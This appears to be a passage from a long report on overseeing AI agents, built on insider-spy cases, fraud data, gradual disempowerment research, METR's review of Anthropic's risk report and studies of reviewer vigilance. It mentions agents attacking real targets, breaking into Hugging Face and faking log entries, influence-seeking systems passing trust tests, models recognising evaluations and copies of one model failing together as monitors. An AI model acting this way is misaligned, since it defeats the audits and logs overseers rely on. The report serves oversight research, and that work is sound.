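Carelessness, family money or printer trouble could have explained each of these on its own. They would have been harder to explain together, but nobody recorded his security violations in his personnel or security file, so a later reviewer could not have seen them together.

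The strongest evidence was in the FBI's computer system, which Hanssen repeatedly searched for his own name and address to find out whether he was under investigation. The system could record such searches, but the FBI did not review the records unless someone had already made an allegation. The inquiry concluded that an audit would have identified him as worth investigating. The searches looked suspicious enough that almost anyone who saw them would have asked for an explanation.

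The FBI spent years looking for a spy. It decided early on that he worked for the CIA, and pursued an innocent CIA officer whose behaviour was sometimes ambiguous. Investigators became so committed to this theory that they gave too little thought to alternatives, and they never opened even a preliminary investigation into an FBI employee. In late 2000, while prosecutors were considering the case against the CIA officer, the FBI received information that identified Hanssen as the spy. According to the inquiry, he had avoided detection for so long because of longstanding failures in the FBI's security, not because he was especially clever.

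### The spy whose work was good

Ana Montes was an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military. Cuban intelligence recruited her in 1984, the year before she joined, and she spied for Cuba until the FBI arrested her in September 2001.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) describes an employee who passed secrets to Cuba. Managers turned to her for tough jobs, and she won promotions, performance awards and one of the highest honours in American intelligence. By these accounts her work was good, and the harm came from passing on the secrets, so a supervisor could have read her reports very carefully without finding any sign of the spying.

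Unlike the FBI with Hanssen, the DIA investigated a warning about Montes. After Cuba shot down an exile group's aircraft in 1996, a colleague suspected that she had helped Cuban intelligence orchestrate the surrounding events. He knew that she opposed US policy on Cuba and had arranged a related meeting the day before the shootdown. He had also heard that she left an emergency shift early. A DIA investigator interviewed Montes and other people who knew about the meeting. Their accounts supported hers, and the investigator could not substantiate the allegation. A few months later, the agency completed a routine review of her security clearance and noted no concerns.

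The investigator knew what to look for and looked for it, but the available facts fit an innocent person almost as well as a spy. Many loyal analysts disagree with government policy, and tired people go home early. A more careful interview might not have helped.

CNN (2016) reports that Scott Carmichael, the DIA officer who questioned Montes, suspected she was hiding something but had no idea what. Four years later, he heard that the FBI was looking for a Cuban spy who had travelled to the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay at a particular time. He checked travel records, which led him to Montes. Her trip had presumably looked like ordinary work until someone had a reason to ask who had been there on those dates. One counterintelligence official told the Pentagon's inquiry that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky".

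The people who look for insider spies may include one. Stars and Stripes (2022) reports that the head of the FBI's Cuba unit described the secret Montes investigation to Robert Hanssen, a longtime colleague who was himself a spy.

Long-running insiders can escape notice for different reasons. Nobody looked at the available evidence against Hanssen, whereas someone did look into Montes but lacked the decisive fact.

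### What an employer can learn about an agent

An employer can watch an AI agent much more closely than it can watch a person. Montes met her Cuban contacts outside the office, where her supervisors couldn't see her. An agent acts only through computers, and somebody could record everything it does on them. A log that covers every system the agent can reach would include any information the agent sends to an outsider.

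Hanssen's case shows the danger of relying on logs that nobody reads. So does the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, in which staff went three days without noticing the agents' attacks on real targets. Logs can also be falsified, and some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face had faked entries in theirs. Even a complete and accurate log mainly records what an agent did, and an authorised action can look the same whatever its purpose.

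Testing is a bigger advantage. Carmichael interviewed Montes once, and his questions let her know that someone had doubts. A company can copy an agent, unlike an employee, then put the copy back in the same situation and question it in many different ways without the original knowing. As with the audit for saboteurs, enough tests can reveal even rare misbehaviour. The method fails if the company does not think of the right situation, or if the copy recognises a test and behaves well.

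Hanssen told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought detection was very likely. It is unclear whether the prospect of an audit would deter an AI agent. If it did, the agent might behave well only when it expected someone to check, which would make test results less reliable.

The most common warning signs in ACFE's survey, such as living beyond one's means or getting divorced, have no equivalent in an AI agent. This may be a smaller loss than it seems, because many honest people also show these signs, and Montes, who spied out of conviction, would not have shown the financial ones.

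The loss of tips could matter more. Colleagues, customers and suppliers exposed far more frauds than managers did, often because they dealt with the perpetrator and noticed something odd. An agent that works mainly with other agents deals with fewer people who might become suspicious. Other agents could report it, but an employer would need evidence that they do.

### Speed and shared models

An agent can also do in minutes what takes a dishonest employee years. The long frauds in the Carnegie Mellon study typically involved dozens of thefts over at least 32 months. A coding agent that takes ten actions per instruction takes 60 actions in six instructions. An audit every three months would interrupt the typical long fraud after about five thefts, but an agent could take thousands of actions in those three months. The durations in ACFE's table are therefore a poor guide to how long an agent's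 misconduct would last. For agents, it makes more sense to schedule audits by the number of actions, or by how much damage those actions could do.

An AI agent's speed can also help the reviewer. A person who steals once a fortnight produces about two dozen suspicious transactions in a year, which may be too few to stand out. An agent that stole every hour would produce that many in a day. But an agent can also steal rarely, so an employer cannot count on its speed to expose it.

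The comparison with employees is weakest where one model fills many jobs. Organisations often divide a sensitive task between two people, so that a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. Recruiting one is risky because that person may refuse and report the approach. In the Carnegie Mellon study, 13 of the 67 insider cases were known to involve an accomplice, and in only one of those were all the accomplices insiders. In ACFE's survey, the median loss was $324,000 for frauds with three or more perpetrators and $55,000 for those with one, although the median duration was 12 months for both.

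If one employee in 1,000 is willing to commit a particular fraud, and each employee's willingness is independent, the chance that two randomly chosen employees are both willing is one in a million. Two copies of the same model may have the same flaw, so the chance that both would go along with the fraud could be close to one in 1,000. They would not need to recruit each other or communicate, because each might make the same choice on its own. An organisation that requires two approvals should be wary of counting two copies of one model as two approvers. Using a copy of the model to monitor the agent would be a little like asking Hanssen to help search for a spy, because the monitor may have the same flaw as the agent.

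Shared flaws also make it more useful to catch one copy of a model doing harm, because the company then has a reason to check every other copy and can search all their logs for the same behaviour. By contrast, the DIA learned almost nothing about its other analysts when it discovered that Montes was a spy.

An employer's trust in a person also rests on years of experience with that person. Such trust can be misplaced, as it was with the XZ attacker. The median loss in ACFE's data was $200,000 for perpetrators with more than ten years' service, compared with $50,000 for those with less than one. With AI agents, a company may replace the underlying model several times a year while leaving the agent's access unchanged. The new model then starts with permissions that the company granted based on experience with the old one.

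## Gradual gains of influence by AI systems

An agent that keeps its access when its model changes may also gain more over time, in two ways. In influence-seeking, an AI system deliberately acquires access, resources or influence over decisions beyond what its task needs. In a gradual handover, many people each give AI systems another task or decision because it saves them time or money, without any system trying to gain anything.

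A handover of tasks to AI systems may involve no influence-seeking, because each new permission may be only what a new task requires. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as involving many agents rather than one. A company that discovers an influence-seeking model can stop using it, but replacing the model would not reverse a handover, since the next model would take over the same tasks.

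### Why an influence-seeking system might do well in training

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that training could produce influence-seeking systems by accident. Training tries out a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking system would have a reason to score well, because people deploy and rely on the systems that do. Training might therefore keep it, along with systems that do what their developers intended. Testing whether a system seems trustworthy might not screen it out, because seeming trustworthy would then be the best way to gain influence.

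Christiano expects such systems to gain influence at first mainly by being useful. They might make money for their owners, or give policy advice so reasonable that officials ask for more. A reviewer who fully understood this work would be right to approve it, but could not infer the system's aim from it, as with Jia Tan's early patches to XZ.

The harm would come later, once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. At that point, influence-seeking systems would have less reason to behave well. Christiano adds that people who quickly fix every small failure may never see a medium-sized one that would lead them to do more.

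The risk depends mainly on how often training would produce a system that seeks influence, and Christiano says he doesn't know. Many different goals would give a system a reason to want influence, and only a small range of goals would match what its developers intended. But training changes a system gradually, so the system may settle on roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, but he was not reporting an observation.

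### How sensible decisions can add up

Christiano also describes a slower failure that doesn't require an AI system that seeks influence. It is easier to train AI to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and to raise a company's profits than to make the company useful. As people rely more on systems that pursue measurable targets, institutions could drift away from what people wanted, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

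Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a related argument about the economy, culture and other systems that society depends on. It has roughly four premises:

- AI systems become able to do more and more of the work that people do now.
- Organisations that use them outcompete organisations that don't.
- People influence institutions partly by taking part in them, so they lose influence as AI systems replace them.
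- The loss is hard to reverse.

None of these requires a hostile AI system or a sudden advance in AI.

A housing association might use an agent to handle repairs. At first the agent reads tenants' reports and suggests which tradesperson to send. The manager always agrees, so after a few months the agent makes the bookings itself. Tradespeople complain about late payment, so it starts paying small bills. Later it also decides which firms are on the approved list, and when the employee who knew the local firms retires, nobody takes over the job. Each decision saves time, and the agent's record is good. But the agent now chooses, hires and pays the firms, although nobody decided that it should run the repairs budget.

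The risk comes from combining permissions. An agent that can pay bills is fairly safe if somebody else chooses the firms, but less so if it can also choose them. Ten permissions make 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. A reviewer who judges the eleventh permission only by itself will not consider any of those pairs.

Competition can make approval reasonable even for someone who knows where the process leads. A manager who has read Kulveit and colleagues and agrees with them may still hand over the bookings, because refusing would raise the organisation's costs and barely affect the wider trend.

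Each premise is open to dispute. People who lose their jobs still have votes, and owners still have legal control of their companies, so much depends on how far influence comes from taking part. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give institutions time to adapt, although people could keep handing tasks to existing systems.

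### Disempowerment in real conversations

There is some evidence on handovers, but it concerns individuals rather than institutions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025, looking for ones that could lead people to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not really their own, or to actions that did not fit their values. In one hypothetical example, a person who cares about a forest but has no time asks an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates their view, the AI has in effect spoken for them.

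A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, asking "should I send this now?" while keeping control of the decision counts as mild. Regularly asking what to do and handing over some significant decisions counts as moderate, and handing over many decisions in several parts of life counts as severe.

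| What the conversation could distort | Severe | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | About 0.5% |
| Value judgements | 0.01% to 0.076% | About 0.5% |
| Actions | 0.01% to 0.076% | About 0.9% |

The right-hand column is an estimate based on the number of moderate and severe conversations that the researchers grouped for closer study, assuming these were all they had found.

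Severe distortion of beliefs was possible in about one conversation in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. The rates varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

Small classification errors could change the severe rates a lot. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human's on a four-level scale, but a moderate conversation rated as severe would still count as within one level. If Opus wrongly rated one conversation in 2,600 as severe, half of the severe cases in the table's first row would be mistakes. The first filter also missed a little over a tenth of the relevant conversations, which could make the rates too low.

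A conversation that could distort someone's beliefs or actions may not have done so. The researchers found signs that 0.048% of conversations had distorted the user's beliefs and 0.018% had distorted their actions. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice don't necessarily tell the chatbot.

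The study's main limitation for understanding gradual change is that it examined one conversation at a time. Someone who handed over one small decision in each of 200 conversations might never receive a rating above mild. The filter for technical conversations also made the study unlikely to find an agent that was collecting permissions.

Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, whose product they were studying, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. If these connections affected the results, they probably did so in opposite directions.

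### What favourable ratings show

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. A company that reviewed only badly rated conversations would therefore find fewer of these than if it reviewed the same number of rated conversations picked at random.

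Users gave lower ratings when they had noticed harm. Ratings were well below average in conversations where an action or value judgement had gone wrong, and these conversations often included expressions of regret. But ratings were above average where users had adopted a false belief. Most of those users still held the belief, so they were judging the conversation by beliefs it had given them.

The ratings do not show that these users were harmed overall, or that they were wrong to be pleased. Someone who asks for a direct answer may be better off with one. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply.

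They also don't show whether Claude was trying to gain influence. Conversations most often risked distorting users' beliefs because Claude agreed too readily with what users already thought, often after they had asked it to confirm their view. A system seeking influence might flatter people, but so might one with no such aim if its training had rewarded answers that people like.

The researchers tested part of that second explanation. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and had Claude answer each one 32 times. They then selected the answers rated highest by a preference model, which scores answers during training. This hardly changed the share of disempowering answers. On these prompts, at least, training on the scores would not have made Claude much more likely to give such answers, but it would not have stopped Claude from giving them either.

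The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. It rose within the riskiest topics too, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase. New Claude models came out around then, but the people who chose to leave ratings may also have changed, and the researchers do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

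### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Evidence about influence-seeking has to come from studies of the models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend, was low. One of its main claims is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist without the company's knowledge.

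Anthropic supports that claim with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the particular training it used, and its tests of the models. It says each makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify "very unlikely" only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This could weaken at least two of the four, its tests of the models and its experience with earlier models, which it also tested.

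In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

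That last doubt makes a reassuring report much weaker evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If the methods always give a reassuring result when the risk is low, but also give one 80% of the time when it is high, the report should lower the reader's estimate only to about 17% (0.16 ÷ 0.96).

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, although METR states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change.

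Limited capability is a good reason to think that risk is low today, but it may not last. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which concerned the much weaker Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, had already relied partly on this reason a year earlier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Companies may therefore find it hard to tell when this reason no longer holds.

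It is also less reassuring about handovers, which do not require a system to deceive anyone. As systems become more capable, METR's main reason for calling the risk low weakens, while people give the systems more tasks and have better reasons to hand over decisions.

### How much direct evidence there is

No public report from 2026 appears to document an AI system that gradually built up influence to pursue its own aims, so there is almost no direct evidence of this behavior.

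The known incidents look quite different from a gradual gain of influence. In the case that Järviniemi and colleagues investigated, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders while trying to complete a test, and the whole episode took days. The incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, which METR's president discussed in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), was a break-in rather than a slow build-up of permissions. The agent that used its record of open-source contributions to sell consulting services comes closer, though somebody may have told it to.

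People have not searched for cases of AI systems gradually gaining influence, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that they don't occur. Anthropic searched 481 million records for incidents like its break-ins, but the first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million records that this stage flagged. An agent that gradually collected permissions inside a company's own systems might have left no such signs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assessed whether they might start running without authorisation. METR's report did not cover indirect undermining of human control, according to a third-party summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026).

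It is also unclear what to search for. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them.

Still, the lack of known cases is some evidence that few agents tend to accumulate access. Agents have often overstepped in clumsy and visible ways, so if many also had this tendency, somebody would probably have noticed a few failed attempts. Many agents also work in short sessions, so they could carry out a plan over months only if they had memory that lasted between sessions or if the same tendency showed up in each one.

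### Reviewing totals instead of steps

Reviewers can, however, look at an agent's total influence as well as the individual steps that increase it. Every three months, a company could list the permissions each agent holds, the money it can spend and the decisions it makes without asking anyone. The housing association's manager had no reason to refuse any single request, but might well have objected to a list of everything the agent could do by then.

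The objection is strong, especially for handovers within a single organisation. A handover can go too far without anyone hiding anything, so an honest count may be enough to reveal it. Counting every quarter also takes far less work than reviewing every action. However, there seems to be no published test of how well such counts would work for AI agents, and they have several weaknesses.

A reviewer can miss gradual growth if the baseline for comparison drifts. If an agent's spending grows by 5% a quarter, each quarter's spending will look much like the last, but after five years it will be 2.65 times as large (1.05²⁰). The reviewer needs to compare it with a fixed starting point and a limit set in advance. Even then, the reviewer cannot tell from the rise alone whether the agent is doing more useful work or has more access than it needs.

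A count of permissions also treats them all as equally important. Permission to change other agents' permissions may matter more than permission to read a hundred folders. The count can stay the same while an agent exchanges trivial permissions for important ones, so a reviewer would still have to read the list and consider what the permissions allow in combination.

An AI system's influence is hardest to measure when people formally make the decisions themselves. A count of delegated decisions would leave out every command that a Claude Code user approves by hand, even if the user approves it by reflex. A company could instead measure how often people reject an agent's suggestions, but a low rate could mean either that the suggestions are good or that people aren't checking them carefully.

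A company could learn more about its dependence on an agent by having people do one of the agent's tasks for a week. If nobody at the association remembers how to choose a repair firm, it depends on its agent more than anyone could tell from a list of permissions. For individuals, Sharma and colleagues propose that assistants check in with users periodically, and that researchers study several of a person's conversations together. Either might reveal a user who hands over one small decision in each of 200 conversations.

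Christiano's argument about measurable targets applies to these counts too. Managers who must limit the number of delegated decisions may keep a person's name on decisions that an agent actually makes. An influence-seeking system would also have reason to prefer kinds of influence that nobody counts.

An organisation can count only the control that it has itself given to an AI system. If 1,000 companies each let the same model control £50,000 of spending, each company will see a small budget, while the model controls £50 million in all. The developer might be able to estimate the total, but its customers could not. Kulveit and colleagues call for more data collection and international coordination, and a count across many organisations and countries would need both.

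## How rarity, time and AI assistance change what reviewers catch

A manager who counts an agent's permissions every three months will usually find nothing wrong, and so will a programmer who approves its commands. When harmful items are rare, people miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

### The same cancers, read twice

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured the effect in 2005 with simulated airport baggage screening. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Wolfe describes a similar experiment in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. Volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-rays of luggage, and missed about 20% of the weapons when half the bags held one and about 40% when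 one bag in 50 did.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested specialists at work because laboratory volunteers have little at stake. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. Even with these additions, only about 1% of everything the radiologists read showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a session of about three hours.

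| | Ordinary work | Single session |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

In ordinary work the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. The six readers in the later session were specialists who expected to see cancers. All six found the same seven of the missed 15, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them.

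The two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, but time pressure there could have made them miss more cancers. The 30% miss rate is based on only 50 cancers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%. The 30% also isn't the hospital's normal miss rate, because the researchers chose the cases and included some cancers that an earlier reader had missed.

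A 2018 experiment found the same effect with emails. People did simulated office work on 300 messages, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, and attacks succeeded most often at the 1% rate. Judging an email resembles judging an agent's command more than reading an X-ray does, because the reader has to work out what the message would do. But each person at the 1% rate saw only three attacks, so the result describes the group rather than any one person.

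Accuracy in that experiment fell roughly logarithmically, by about the same number of percentage points for each tenfold drop in the rate of attacks. As targets went from 50% to 1% of items, misses rose by about 14 points per tenfold drop among the 2005 volunteers and by about 11 among the radiologists. If that continued down to one target in 10,000, people would miss 50% to 60% of targets. This is a long extrapolation, and testing it would take a very large experiment, because even ten targets would require 100,000 items.

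Data from a game come closer to such low rates. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players looking for illegal items found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. But the players regularly found other illegal items, which suggests that success with one kind of target does not keep people alert to another. A programmer who often rejects an agent's overcomplicated plans could still miss a kind of harm they have never seen.

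### Expectation, attention and haste

Part of the effect occurs because people require more evidence before flagging something when targets are rare. This is reasonable, since most things that faintly resemble a rare target are harmless. For example, a glimpse of light brown fur in a city park isn't enough evidence to report a lion. The higher threshold causes more misses and fewer false alarms.

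Besides raising their threshold, the radiologists probably became worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. If that ability had stayed the same, a rise in misses from 12% to 30% should have cut their false alarms from 27% to about 10%, on the standard statistical model, but they fell only to 20%. Chen and Howe (2016) interpret the data the same way in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The evidence is thin, though, because the 20% is just ten healthy cases.

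Mind wandering and haste can also make people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people who rarely see a target start to answer faster, and that the resulting misses are easy to reduce.

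Chen and Howe note that a chance to correct a hasty answer helps only in simple searches. In difficult searches, people miss as many rare targets as before, and making them search for longer doesn't help either. With an approval prompt, a second chance would also require a pause between the approval and the command, because a user who notices the danger after the command runs can't undo the deletion of a folder.

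Rarity made people more reluctant to flag things in some experiments and more willing in others. In the latter, people who judged coloured dots, threatening faces or unethical research proposals became more willing to flag ambiguous items as real cases grew rarer. One explanation for the mixed results is that participants learned whether their judgments were right in only some of the studies. Users of coding agents probably learn from feedback to approve commands, because refusing a harmless one delays the work immediately, while approving a harmful one may have no visible result.

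### What frequent planted defects measure

People soon learn to expect danger in experiments where harm is common, such as the one by Hossain and colleagues and scalex.dev's browser game. The prevalence effect is therefore a reason to doubt high catch rates from these experiments.

The radiologists' odds of catching a cancer were 88 to 12 when cancers were common and 70 to 30 when they were rare, a drop of about two thirds. If rarity cut the odds by the same proportion for the volunteers who saw Hossain's fullest display, their catch rate would fall from 76% to about 50%. The tasks are very different, so this only illustrates how much a high prevalence could matter.

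Rarity is less of a problem in experiments that show each person only one planted item. The programmers in the study by Braz and colleagues each reviewed one change, so they had not seen a series of flaws that could teach them to expect more. Their expectations came mostly from their ordinary work, although being in a study may have put them on guard. The same is true of Anthropic's testers, so their 13.6% figure needs less correction for rarity than the higher figures.

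An automated check that blocks most harmful actions also makes harmful actions rarer among those a human reviewer sees. Suppose that 100 actions in a million are harmful and the check stops 89 of them. Reviewers who catch 13.6% of the remaining 11 would miss about 9.5. If the extra rarity halved their catch rate, they would miss about 10.3. The check is still well worth having, because without it reviewers with the original 13.6% catch rate would miss about 86.

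### When a second reviewer helps

How much a second reviewer adds depends partly on what happens when the two disagree. According to Chen and Howe, Breast Screen Victoria in Australia has two radiologists read every mammogram and asks a third to decide if they differ. A stricter rule would flag a case if either reader did. Suppose that each reader catches 70% of cancers and flags 20% of healthy cases, as in the ordinary work that Evans and colleagues measured, and that the readers' mistakes are independent:

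| Rule | Cancers caught | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 70% | 20% |
| Two readers, and a third decides disagreements | 78% | 10% |
| Two readers, and either can flag | 91% | 36% |

The third reader mainly reduces false alarms. Most organisations that require two approvals for a change use the stricter rule, under which either person can refuse. It catches the most harm but nearly doubles the interruptions.

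It is probably too optimistic to assume that two reviewers miss things independently. Chen and Howe describe earlier laboratory work in which two people who searched the same images for rare targets did no better than the better of the two would have done alone, because they tended to miss the same targets. Rarity may contribute to these shared misses, since both people had seen the same long run of images without targets.

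A second reader also can't find what the image doesn't show. Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and Zappa (1995), in *The detectability of breast cancer by screening mammography*, went back to the earlier mammograms of 134 women in Florence whose cancer was found only after a negative result. They found suspicious signs that the screening had missed in about 16 of the women (12%) and minimal signs in about 35 (26%). In the other 61% or so, the cancer had not been visible. A second reader might have caught most of the 16 and some of the 35, but none of the rest. Similarly, two programmers who review a change can't detect harm that depends on facts neither of them has.

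A second reviewer may know things the first doesn't, and should add more by forming a view before learning the first one's verdict. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before making their own. A colleague's approval may well have the same effect. Two people who start from the same wrong theory can also both look in the wrong place, as the FBI did when it assumed that the spy it was hunting worked for the CIA.

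### Help from AI

An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, and years before agents became common, AI tools were finding flaws that people had missed. In 2024 OpenAI reported that models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with a model raised fewer false alarms than the model alone and caught about as many bugs. Newer checkers have found mistakes in published AI papers and errors planted in psychology manuscripts, which suggests that the same kind of help works for research.

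Fixing a flaw takes different skills from finding one, and AI help with fixing is less well tested. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (*Helpful or Harmful?*, 2026) designed a controlled experiment in which developers repair real security flaws with and without a chatbot, and hidden tests check whether each flaw is gone. They expected chatbot use to lead to more false fixes, which pass the visible tests of whether the program works but leave it insecure.

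So far they have run a pilot with eight PhD students, who each repaired two flaws alone and two with help:

| | Alone | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Secure repairs | 7 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| False fixes | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Ran out of time | 5 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Average time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The difference in false fixes goes against the researchers' hypothesis, but all these differences could easily be due to chance. The chatbot, GPT-4o mini, was also small and already old. Students said they relied on it with little checking because they didn't understand the systems involved. If that is typical, the outcome depends almost entirely on how good the chatbot is. The main study is meant to include 60 freelance developers and newer models.

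Earlier experiments summarised by Biolo and colleagues had mixed results on whether assistants make code less secure. In one with 47 people, those who used an assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks, yet rated it as more secure. In another, with 58 people, the differences were only marginal, and in a third, with 25, the assistant improved security on the harder of two problems. In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave 76 people a version of ChatGPT that recommended an insecure method, and warnings did not stop them from relying on it too much.

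False alarms also take up reviewers' time. When 17 professional developers tried an AI tool that looked for vulnerabilities in their own companies' code, only 18% of its alerts were useful without significant problems, so they had to read five or six alerts for each useful one.

### A flaw found and a flaw ruled out

When an AI tool points to a flaw, the reviewer can check it, but when the tool finds nothing, the reviewer only has a reason to be less careful. Whether the tool helps can depend on how much less careful they become.

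Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 40% of flaws, a tool catches 30%, and their misses are independent. If the reviewer still reads everything as carefully, the two together catch 58% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4). If the reviewer stops reading whenever the tool finds nothing, they catch 30%, which is worse than having no tool. The tool improves the total only if the reviewer still catches more than about 14% of the flaws it misses.

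If a tool catches 70% of flaws, the reviewer could stop reading altogether and the result would still be better than 40%. Added confidence is therefore most dangerous when the tool is mediocre, or when it is good overall but rarely finds the kind of flaw present. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to record both how many flaws people find with help and what they do after the tool wrongly finds nothing.

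### Training for approval

Companies often train models on people's ratings, so reviewers' judgements also shape the systems they review. In 2024 Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training on human approval, and found that the training made answers more convincing but no more correct. After the training, people were about 24 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer to a reading question and about 18 points more likely to accept a wrong program.

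Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents could make this worse over time. A tired user approves quickly, and if the company treats the approval as a sign of success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These give the next user less reason to look closely, so approvals become even less careful.

They present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it. Results from Wen and colleagues support one link, that training on approval can lead to answers people wrongly accept. Evidence on a related question is more reassuring. When Sharma and colleagues picked the answers that a preference model scored highest, the share of disempowering answers hardly changed. Nobody seems to have shown the other link, in which the trained system makes reviewers less careful and their ratings then feed back into training. A company could guard against the loop by comparing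 approvals with an independent measure of review quality before training on them, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

### Do reviewers lose the skill?

Mitchell and colleagues claim more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge about an irony of automation. She pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, which leaves the operator least prepared for the rare occasion when the machine fails.

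Their most relevant evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland. It compared examinations done without AI before and after doctors began using AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the AI arrived and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of about a fifth. Finding such growths takes the kind of skill that reviewers need. But the study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain some or all of the fall.

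The other evidence is less direct:

- People who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. They may simply have been working less hard, and nobody measured whether they became worse at spotting errors.
- Research from the 1990s found that people who watch over an automated system lose track of what it is doing and struggle to take over. That is a loss of awareness in the moment, which a good briefing might restore, and not necessarily a loss of skill.
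- Programmers and a doctor have written that supervising AI dulled their attention or their thinking. These accounts show that the problem exists for some people, but people without it have less reason to write about it.

Two studies of programmers are weak evidence to the contrary. Neither the study by Dissanayake and colleagues nor *From Preventive to Reactive* found a clear link between experience with AI and performance. Both compared different people at one point in time, so differences in habits or ability might have hidden a loss in performance.

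Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to follow a plan as it unfolds. This is a good reason to expect supervising an agent to be harder, but it doesn't show that reviewers' skill fades. To test that directly, researchers could randomly assign programmers to work with or without agents for several months, then give everyone the same planted defects to find unaided.

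The risk may be greater for beginners. An experienced programmer who loses some skill can practise again, but someone who has always worked with an agent may never have learned to judge its code, in which case occasional refresher exercises would help little.

### Which changes have been tested

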